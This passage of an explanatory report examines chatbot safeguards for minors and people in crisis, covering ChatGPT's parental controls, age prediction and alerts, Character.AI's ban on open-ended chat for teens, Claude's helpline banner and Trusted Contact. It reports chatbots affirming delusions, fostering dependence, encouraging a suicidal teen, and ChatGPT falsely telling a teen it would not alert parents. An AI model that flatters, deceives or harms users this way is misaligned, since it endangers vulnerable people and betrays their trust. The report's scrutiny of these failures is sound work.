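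No penalty or judgment over a missing reminder appears to have become public in either state by late November 2026. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and she can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. On 17 November 2026 she set up a unit to enforce AI safety laws, and Crowell & Moring list the companion law among those it will use. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law.

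Under SB 243, only someone injured by a violation can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. A family would have to show that a pop-up would have made a difference, and no published trial could help them prove it. Adam's Law drops the fixed sum for private claims and requires actual harm (TCPAWorld, *California Opens the Courthouse Door*). But it lets public prosecutors seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

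## What can parental controls and age checks do?

A user can dismiss ChatGPT's break reminder with one click. Since 29 September 2025, parents have been able to set limits that are harder for a teenager to ignore, and OpenAI may alert them if their child seems to be in danger. Since January 2026, the company has used software to estimate which users are under 18, so it can protect teenagers whose parents haven't set up these controls.

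Parental controls and age checks are based on the assumption that the danger arises because a young user is vulnerable and no adult knows what is going on. That may often be true, but a parent can't change how readily a model agrees with its user. Of the settings a parent controls, only the memory setting directly affects one of the proposed causes of validation failures. Most of the others limit exposure at best. Alerts come after the harm has begun, and in outside tests they often came late or not at all.

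### What a parent can switch off

A parent and teenager link their accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts it, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either can end the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Linking does not let a parent read the teenager's chats.

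By December 2026, a parent could change these settings:

| Setting | Default | Possible effect on validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | On in most regions | Keeps some old beliefs out of new chats |
| Quiet hours (no access) | Off | Less exposure |
| Voice mode | On | Moves the teenager to the text models |
| Reduced sensitive content | On | Less romantic and violent role-play |
| Use of chats to improve models | On | None on the current model |
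| Study mode, study hours | Off | Little, outside homework |
| Image generation, health data, web browsing, network access for code | On where available | None obvious |

The option for parents to turn off memory is the most promising of these controls. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, notes from commercial memory systems made GPT-5.2 far more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view on moral questions. If ChatGPT's memory works similarly, turning it off should remove much of that effect.

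However, it isn't clear how much the switch turns off. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) said that ChatGPT would no longer save or use memories, while *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) said that parents could disable "memory or chat history". The current help page mentions only saved memories and doesn't say whether ChatGPT can still draw on past chats in other ways. It also says that some changes may apply only to new conversations, so a teenager could perhaps continue an old chat that already treats a delusion as fact.

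Switching off memory also has a drawback, because memory can preserve a warning sign. In one test, a supposed 13-year-old told ChatGPT about voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it recommended talking to an adult.

Quiet hours could do some good. A teenager who can't open ChatGPT after 10 p.m. may sleep, and can't simply click "Keep chatting" to continue. But like any break, quiet hours don't address any cause of validation failures, so the model will be just as likely to agree with the teenager in the morning.

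The case for turning off voice is weaker, because the voice models' lower scores on OpenAI's tests don't prove that typing is safer.

### What triggers an alert

An automated system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and specially trained staff review what it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company aims to do this within an hour. The parent learns the type of concern and may get a list of support services, but does not see any of the conversation.

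OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating in September 2026. It also tells parents when it permanently closes a teenager's account over violence, and has begun notifying them of some temporary suspensions and ended conversations.

OpenAI's stated reasons for alerting parents do not include delusions or mania. A 16-year-old who believed, as Allan Brooks did, that he had broken the world's encryption could happily develop the theory for three weeks without giving the company any of those reasons.

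### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to add the European Union some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system considers the age the user gave, how old the account is, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may also consider the general topics of conversation.

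Users the system judges to be under 18 get a version of ChatGPT that reduces gore, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI has called this version ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. Users who give an age from 13 to 17 also get it. Parental alerts still require a linked account.

Adults whom the system wrongly classes as teenagers can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults still objected because they saw the check as an invasion of privacy.

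OpenAI had not published error rates for its age checks by August 2026, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families. The best available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, is that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to the same report. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million as adults.

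OpenAI could identify more minors by lowering the threshold, but it would then misclassify more adults. Suppose that 800 million weekly users are adults and the system wrongly classes 5% of them (an invented rate) as minors. The teenage version would then have 40 million adults alongside the 88 million correctly identified minors, so nearly a third of its users would be adults.

In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle school and locker combinations, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

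A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on usage over time, and the test can't measure how often the system mistakes real teenagers for adults. But OpenAI had said it would default to the safer version when it had incomplete information or wasn't confident of someone's age. That rule seems clearly to apply to a new account whose user claims to be 13.

### Does the teenage version reply differently?

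The content filters don't address a chatbot's agreement with a user's delusion or despair. The behaviour rules for under-18s that OpenAI tightened in August 2026 are more relevant. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should avoid romantic language, not foster emotional dependence and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. A model that followed these rules would be less likely to feed one common delusion, that the chatbot is a conscious being with a special bond to the user.

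Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, also tested this. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky supported a separate version for teenagers in principle. The organization's testers asked ChatGPT 168 questions about friendship, feelings and growing up before and after the August launch, using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were functionally the same. When a tester wrote about friends who thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

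The results for mental health were mixed. Clinicians considered much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting. For 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on psychosis prompts it fell from 64% to 32%. When a tester described more and more coincidences that seemed personally meaningful, ChatGPT invited them to keep talking to it about what they were noticing. The invitation didn't confirm the delusion, but a careful adult would have been arranging help.

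ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Nearly every earlier reply to these prompts contained one, often to check whether the user was safe or feeling faint, but only 13% of later replies did. This gave the model fewer chances to detect a risk it had missed.

Common Sense Media warns that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. OpenAI did change ChatGPT's default models in August, so the new version for teenagers may not have caused either the gains or the losses.

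*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also promised teenagers more frequent break reminders. The testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who switches between chats could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing one.

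### Do the alerts arrive?

In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm from linked teenage accounts. Torney told Engadget that alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and that some never came.

In 2026, the organisation set up more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers played four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

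OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts, and later added the delay to its help page. The delay explains some of the failures but not all, because some of the accounts had been linked for longer, though Common Sense Media doesn't say how many. The delay is also a weakness, since a frightened parent may link the accounts on the same evening that a child is in danger.

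Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the August launch, testers used one account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, 251 such prompts from another account also led to two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic concerned. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the testers continued.

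Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection on the first night of a crisis. But the older accounts had also been linked for longer, and the ones that led to alerts were on paid plans, while the new accounts were free. Testers could separate these explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day, and sending the same messages from free and paid ones.

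### Use and workarounds

The controls don't help if parents don't link their accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with them but gave no number. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

Research on social media has had similar results. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and found that 51 of them either didn't work as described or were difficult to use, Engadget reported. Fairplay found that parents had to tap through several pages to reach many of Instagram's safety options for teenagers. ChatGPT's controls are fairly simple by comparison, with all the settings on one page. But these studies didn't examine whether the tools make children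 better off, and social media settings are only loosely comparable to chatbot settings.

Determined teenagers can get around ChatGPT's controls in several ways. They can evade quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device. They can also unlink their account, which sends the parent a notice, or open a new one and claim to be adults. These workarounds matter more for a 13-year-old who believes only the chatbot understands him than for one who drifts into late-night chats.

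Golin would prefer protective defaults that parents can relax. OpenAI has done this for sensitive content, but it leaves memory on and quiet hours off unless a parent changes the settings. If California's Adam's Law covers ChatGPT, as lawyers expect, many children will have default limits on time and lasting memory from July 2027.

### When a parent is part of the problem

One of Common Sense Media's four fictional teenagers is Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and whose father abuses her. She tells ChatGPT that her father will kill her if it contacts him. Common Sense Media counted the lack of a parental alert as a failure in her case too, but alerting the father of a real girl in that position could be more dangerous than not alerting him.

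OpenAI's design gives her some protection. She has to agree to the link, she can end it, and the alert would not quote what she wrote. But an abusive parent can force a child to accept an invitation, and would be notified if she unlinked the account. Human reviewers could in principle notice that the parent is the threat, but OpenAI's help page doesn't say what they should do in that case. Letting a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give them someone else to go to for help.

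Most parents are not like Amara's father, and leaving them uninformed also has drawbacks. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports the eating-disorder alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on their families. She accepts that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the illness.

Privacy matters even in a loving home, because teenagers who expect a chatbot to alert their parents may hide their distress or use another chatbot. OpenAI should therefore at least be honest with teenagers about the alerts. In September 2026, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. If a teenager confided in ChatGPT because of that promise and their parents then received an alert, the teenager might not confide in anyone the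 next time.

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy must be traded off. A parent can impose quiet hours or switch off memory without anyone reading a chat, but alerts do create a conflict between the two. Golin suggests trying alerts with a smaller group first, to find out whether they both flag the right messages and leave teenagers better off.

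### Adults

Parental controls would not have helped Brooks, who was in his late forties when he came to believe in his discoveries, or Alice Carrier, who was 24 when she died. When OpenAI determines that a linked user has turned 18, it removes the controls, stops the alerts and turns off the teenage protections, even if the user is in the middle of a crisis. From then on, the user can name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify about a serious risk of suicide.

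## What did Character.AI achieve by ending open-ended chat for minors?

In November 2025, Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with those characters. This went further than parental controls, which leave a teenager with a chatbot that may still affirm despair or a delusion.

For the teenagers it kept out, the ban ended validation failures from Character.AI's characters, whatever had caused them. The number of teenagers kept out is uncertain, because the company's age check could make mistakes and at first covered only the United States. Adults kept the same kind of product. The lawsuits and bankruptcy that followed don't show whether teenagers ended up better off.

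### Why a character is harder to correct than an assistant

Anyone can create a character on the platform, which the company markets as "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes characters ranging from video-game heroes to imitations of Elon Musk.

ChatGPT's default role is a helpful assistant, and its safety training is built around that role. A user-made character has a different role, such as a devoted girlfriend or a vampire. If a lonely boy tells the vampire that they will be together after death, a careful chatbot would question him, but agreeing suits the story best. The open models that Lu and colleagues tested tended to be less safe the further they moved from the assistant role, and Character.AI's users deliberately ask the model to move away from it.

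Affection adds to the problem, because conversations in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied tended to last longer after romantic talk. A romantic character that professes love is doing what the user wants, although the same behavior from ChatGPT is a fault.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, describes both problems. According to the complaint, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. According to court documents reported by Duffy (2026) in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the chatbot encouraged him to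 "come home" to it moments before he died. "Come home" is an ordinary line in a fantasy romance, but it means something else to a boy who has talked about suicide. A model or classifier has to detect that difference, even though fictional characters often talk about death too.

Chatbots can also be risky in roles other than romantic ones. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that two Texas families alleged a chatbot told a young user to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Nolan also describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in which a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein stayed in role and kept flirting with a reporter after she claimed to be a child.

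### From two hours a day to none

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of these chats a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

Character.AI said that reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concession was important because a filter can remove sex and violence from a conversation and still leave a teenager dependent on the character. Futurism noted that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research.

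Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, called the ban "the right thing to do" and referred to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable, according to ccstartup. If that had been his only concern, a cap on the length of each chat might have been enough, but a daily time limit would not, because a teenager could return to the same chat the next day.

The company replaced open-ended chat for minors with guided formats, including Stories. In Stories, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has one generated, and makes choices as the plot branches (Engadget, *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*). Minors could still make images and videos.

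Stories gives teenagers fewer chances to confide in a character and get a personal reply. But unless Character.AI filters story premises carefully, a girl could still write one about herself and the character she misses. According to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025), the company said Stories wouldn't reuse sensitive content from old chats, which should reduce how much carries over from them.

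eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that minors could still read their old chats. A teenager whose character had agreed that nobody else understood him could therefore reread that reply. Deleting the chats would have prevented this but made the loss of open-ended chat harsher.

### What a ban can and can't prevent

In the test that imagines a chatbot with a single flaw, the ban passes whichever flaw causes the bad replies. If a teenager can't write to the character, it doesn't matter whether approval reward, drift or missed risk would have made it agree. The ban is the only safeguard of 2025 that doesn't depend at all on diagnosing the cause correctly.

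Its effect on teenagers' lives also depends on where they go next. As a rough guide, the cut in the number of affirming replies that minors receive is

$$\text{reduction} = c\,(1 - d\,k)$$

Here *c* is the share of minors' chatting on Character.AI that the ban stops, *d* is the share of the stopped chatting that moves to other chatbots, and *k* is how often those chatbots affirm dangerous beliefs compared with Character.AI's characters. The numbers below are invented.

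| Chatting stopped (*c*) | Moves elsewhere (*d*) | Relative risk there (*k*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 68% fewer affirming replies |
| 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 34% fewer |
| 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 48% fewer |
| 80% | 80% | 1.5 | 16% more |

The last row shows the most worrying outcome. Even a ban that works perfectly on one app can do harm overall if most of the app's users move to a worse one.

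The formula measures the amount of chatting rather than the number of users because the most attached users chat the most and have the strongest reason to evade a ban. If one in ten minors evades the ban, and those minors did half of the chatting, the ban stops only the other half.

Some obvious alternatives to Character.AI have since become less risky for role-play. ChatGPT's version for teenagers refuses to role-play, although testers found that it still talked like a friend, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Meta also closed its AI characters to teenagers. But a small companion app with no age check and few safety staff could easily be worse than Character.AI, and its operators might welcome the teenagers who leave.

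### How the company decided who was a minor

Character.AI built its own model to estimate users' ages from the kinds of characters they chat with and from other site and third-party data. It planned to run new and existing users through the model, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. An adult whom the model mistook for a minor could appeal through Persona, an outside company that ChatGPT also uses. Persona would ask for a selfie first, and for a government ID only if the selfie was inconclusive.

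Judging age by choice of character works poorly for new accounts, which have no history. A teenager who knows how the system works could also evade it by starting with characters that adults prefer, while adults who enjoy school stories would be more likely to face an age check. RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI age assurance pop up appears* described adults who received warnings but couldn't find the option to verify their age, though it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

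Mistaking an adult for a teenager hurts Character.AI's business more than OpenAI's. ChatGPT becomes more cautious with that adult, but Character.AI takes away open-ended chat, the main reason to use the app. The company therefore had a commercial reason to flag fewer people, which would let more minors through.

In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Garcia called the company's plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would verify ages. On the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the age checks ran only in the United States, citing the company's support page. Elsewhere, the ban presumably relied on the ages users had given, which are a weak barrier. In a report by the British organisation Internet Matters, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 said they used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13.

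A stricter age check would also intrude more on users' privacy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer in *Child safety vs privacy* that every form of age verification invades privacy. Character.AI's layered approach spares most adults from showing an ID by examining their behaviour on the site.

### What the aftermath can't tell us

Hundreds of contractors working for Meta tested Character.AI and other chatbots from fake accounts with birthdates that made the users under 18, in a project that ran until at least April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* gives no results. Because the accounts used underage birthdates, the tests could only show whether the ban worked on teenagers who were honest about their age, not how easily a teenager could get in by lying.

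Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a filing in the company's later bankruptcy quotes a character called Kai telling a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". The exchange may predate the ban, so it isn't evidence that the ban failed.

The courts have not resolved the question either. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available. Those cases concerned events before the ban, and an agreement to settle does not establish which side was right. Kentucky sued the same month, alleging that the chatbots had "preyed on children". In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational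 woes*. Such a character could mislead an adult just as badly, and the age limit does not address that risk.

Because the ban had a fixed date and age limit, researchers could measure its effect fairly well. American users aged 17 and 18 are similar, but only the 17-year-olds were supposed to lose open-ended chat in November 2025. A study could follow both groups for several months and compare their loneliness, sleep, self-harm and use of other chatbots. It would have to group users by their real ages, because the age model's mistakes would otherwise blur the comparison.

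### Did the ban remove a danger or a support?

Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that keeping under-18s off chatbots would "save a lot of lives". Common Sense Media warned in its assessment of Character.AI that the product could confuse users about reality and create unhealthy attachments that get in the way of human relationships.

The same assessment accepts that companions may relieve loneliness and mentions at least two studies suggesting they do, but says these claims rest on "shaky ground". A bullied teenager may find a patient character easier to talk to than anyone at school. But Garcia alleged that her son's relationship with a chatbot led him to withdraw from his family. A companion that replaces other people leaves a teenager with less support when it fails.

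Losing a companion chatbot can also hurt young users. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but said the company hadn't addressed how suddenly losing access might affect those who had become dependent. Character.AI apologised to its teenage users, and Anand said a backlash wouldn't change the decision.

Character.AI gave minors 27 days before ending open-ended chat. A shrinking time limit is a sensible way to end a habit, but it is less suited to a relationship, because the teenager spends the last weeks waiting for the character to disappear. It might have been better for the character to step out of its role, say plainly that it was software, and help the user choose a person to talk to. Users identified as minors later may have had less time. According to PiunikaWeb, an employee said the company would immediately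 move anyone it predicted to be under 18 to the restricted version.

Free speech is a weaker objection to Character.AI's decision than it would be to a law requiring the same change. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the First Amendment encourages private companies to make such choices for themselves.

The case for the ban is strongest for characters that act as lovers or confidants, because the character's devotion is the source of both the comfort and the danger. The case is weaker for teenagers who were writing adventure stories with a pirate character, though the Stories feature preserved part of what they had. Character.AI hadn't shown that it could make its characters safe for a suicidal 14-year-old, so closing the chats was probably the right decision, although it could have handled the closure better.

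### What adults kept

Jain also objected that the ban left in place the design features that create dependence, "not just for children, but also for people over 18". Adults could still talk to the characters, so a 17-year-old who lost access to a companion in November 2025 could presumably return to it at 18. In July 2026 the company added short drama series whose characters adults could chat and role-play with, according to Feedbagel's *Character.ai launches AI-produced microdramas with interactive chat features for users 18+*.

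The company changed the models behind its characters to save money. It stopped developing its own from scratch and began adapting open-weight models, which other developers release for anyone to run. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports this, citing 404 Media's coverage of a court declaration by Colin Adams, Anand's successor. The switch could have made characters more or less likely to affirm a delusion, depending on which models the company chose and how it trained them further.

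The company also had growing reasons to keep adults chatting. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, while computing cost $10 million a month in 2025.

### Will the ban survive the sale?

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The ban may have contributed, but Adams said the company had always struggled to make a profit, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that a company can't afford to exclude minors.

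State attorneys general demanded that any sale of Character.AI address child safety, age checks and privacy. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the company's standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 2 December the company chose a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, to buy the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to upholding the platform's safety standards, but doesn't say whether it will keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors. The buyer may also have to run the age checks without most of the people who knew the system, because 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*.

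A judge was due to consider the sale of Character.AI's app on 7 December. The buyer will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Teenagers the company had correctly identified as minors might therefore also lose Stories and their old chats. If the company sorts accounts by its own age estimates, a 15-year-old it had mistaken for an adult would keep his characters, and the buyer would acquire his chats with them.

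## Who is contacted in a crisis, and does it help?

Adults can still use chatbots that bar teenagers, and some write to them when they are thinking of suicide. A company can then show the user a hotline number, alert someone the user named in advance, or connect the user with a clinician. Hotline referrals probably reach the most people, but the user has to make the call. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced on 7 May 2026, alerts a friend or relative, but only if the user set it up beforehand. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a network of therapists, but the network doesn't appear to have opened by early December 2026.

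None of this changes how readily the model validates a user's despair or delusions. Hotline referrals and Trusted Contact are triggered mainly by talk of suicide or self-harm, so they offer little to someone who is manic or delusional but not suicidal.

The strongest argument for telling another person comes from cases like that of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it didn't report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

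Rottenberg had a therapist but kept these thoughts from that person, which complicates the comparison between a chatbot and a therapist. She may have confided in a chatbot partly because it wouldn't tell anyone. An alert to other people might have helped her, but she might have told the chatbot less if it could send one.

### A number on the screen

ChatGPT refers suicidal users to a crisis line such as 988, and California's SB 243 now requires companion chatbots to make crisis referrals. In December 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement for its chatbot, Claude. A classifier scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds them, a banner offers the user a helpline by phone, text or chat. The organisation ThroughLine supplies the helplines from its directory of services in more than 170 countries.

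The classifier is separate from Claude, so the banner can appear even when Claude misreads a message. The banner won't appear if both miss the same indirect sign.

According to Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the crisis helpline banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. Anthropic explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it chose this broad trigger because it would rather offer support someone doesn't need than miss a person who does. After a user dismisses the banner, it won't appear again for about two hours. Users would soon ignore a banner above every reply, but a crisis can get much worse in two hours, and during that time the user depends on Claude to repeat the referral.

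Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude using accounts that represented 13- to 17-year-olds. When testers signalled self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and let them call or text 988 from the chat. It maintained this response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media also concluded that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform users, listen to them or refer them elsewhere.

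Anthropic's own tests suggest that responding well to one alarming message is much easier than doing so throughout a conversation. These are the shares of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation with an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

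If tested only on single messages, Opus 4.1 would have looked almost as good as its successors. A hotline number in the first reply is therefore weak evidence that the user will get good advice an hour later.

### Do people call, and does calling help?

Anthropic's December account gives no figure for how many users click on the banner, and OpenAI's announcements give none for how many people call a hotline after ChatGPT suggests it. Either company could count clicks fairly easily. Finding out what happened next would be harder, because callers can stay anonymous and Anthropic sends helplines nothing about the user, so researchers can't connect the call to the chat. That privacy may make a frightened person more willing to call.

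Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress, but it doesn't name the studies, and it wrote this guidance with organisations whose services it recommends. Reducing distress by the end of a call is valuable, but it doesn't establish that fewer callers go on to attempt suicide, because the distress may return later and some callers would have calmed down anyway. A study of suicidal behaviour would have to follow callers for months and compare them with similar people who didn't call. Even then, any difference might arise because the callers were already more willing to accept help.

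Claude's banner may also offer a safety plan from Koko, a non-profit that makes free, anonymous mental health tools. In about five minutes, users write down their warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic calls safety planning "widely recommended", which is a weaker claim than saying it prevents suicide attempts. Even if plans made with a clinician do prevent them, a short plan made alone would need its own trial. The banner is also awkwardly timed, because it appears when people seem to be in trouble, while Anthropic advises them to make the plan when they feel steadier.

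### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact is meant for people who find it hard to ask for help. These are the steps in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's later help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

1. An adult with a personal account opts in and names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The contact receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. The feature doesn't work until then.
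3. An automated system monitors the user's chats for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the system finds it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages him to get in touch with the contact himself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. Specially trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or app notification. The alert contains no chat details or transcripts.

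Step 4 may be the most useful part for some people, because a user who messages his sister himself can explain what is wrong. It also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to avoid it. Users can remove their contact at any time, but it isn't clear from OpenAI's announcement whether removing the contact at this point stops the alert.

In May, OpenAI said that talk of self-harm triggered alerts, but its later help page mentions only suicide. If the company narrowed the trigger as well as the wording, alerts may no longer cover users who harm themselves without wanting to die.

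The message tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks the contact to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The contact can then open more details and learn that the user discussed suicide.

OpenAI gives contacts sensible advice in *Being someone's trusted contact*. It advises them to ask the user calmly and directly about suicide, and reassures them that research shows asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. They can also offer to call a helpline with the user. If they can't get through, they should try another way and consider asking someone else to check on the user. OpenAI also tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. That is fair to friends without training, but when an alert arrives, the contact may be the only person in the user's life who knows about it.

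### How many people could an alert reach?

An alert helps only if every step works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people at risk have enrolled and have a contact who accepted. The system detects 80% of those in danger, reviewers confirm 90% of the detected cases, and 70% of contacts act on the alert. The share of people at risk whom the feature reaches is

$$0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.0252$$

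or about 2.5%. For 10,000 people at risk, it looks like this:

| Step | Rate | People remaining | Overall reach if this rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 5% | 500 | 50.4% |
| Detected | 80% | 400 | 3.2% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 90% | 360 | 2.8% |
| Contact acts | 70% | 252 | 3.6% |

Enrolment matters most because it has by far the most room to improve. Doubling enrolment to 10% would raise the reach to 5.04%, slightly more than making the other three steps perfect would. OpenAI could therefore do more good by persuading people to sign up than by building a better detector.

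An opt-in alert such as Trusted Contact can't replace a hotline referral, which doesn't need enrolment. If ChatGPT detected the same 80% of people at risk and showed all of them a hotline number, only 3.15% of those who saw it would have to call for the hotline to reach as many people as Trusted Contact. Equal reach wouldn't mean equal benefit, though, because a conversation with a counsellor and a visit from a friend are different kinds of help.

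The calculation applies the same rates to everyone at risk, which is probably too optimistic. If only 2% of the people in the greatest danger enrol, the feature reaches 1% of them. Enrolled users may also write more guardedly because they know what could set off an alert. If that lowered detection from 80% to 50%, the reach at 5% enrolment would fall to about 1.6%.

The 80% detection rate may be an overestimate. OpenAI modelled Trusted Contact on its alerts for parents, which often came late or not at all in outside tests. The company disputes those results and argues that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

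### NPR goes looking for the feature

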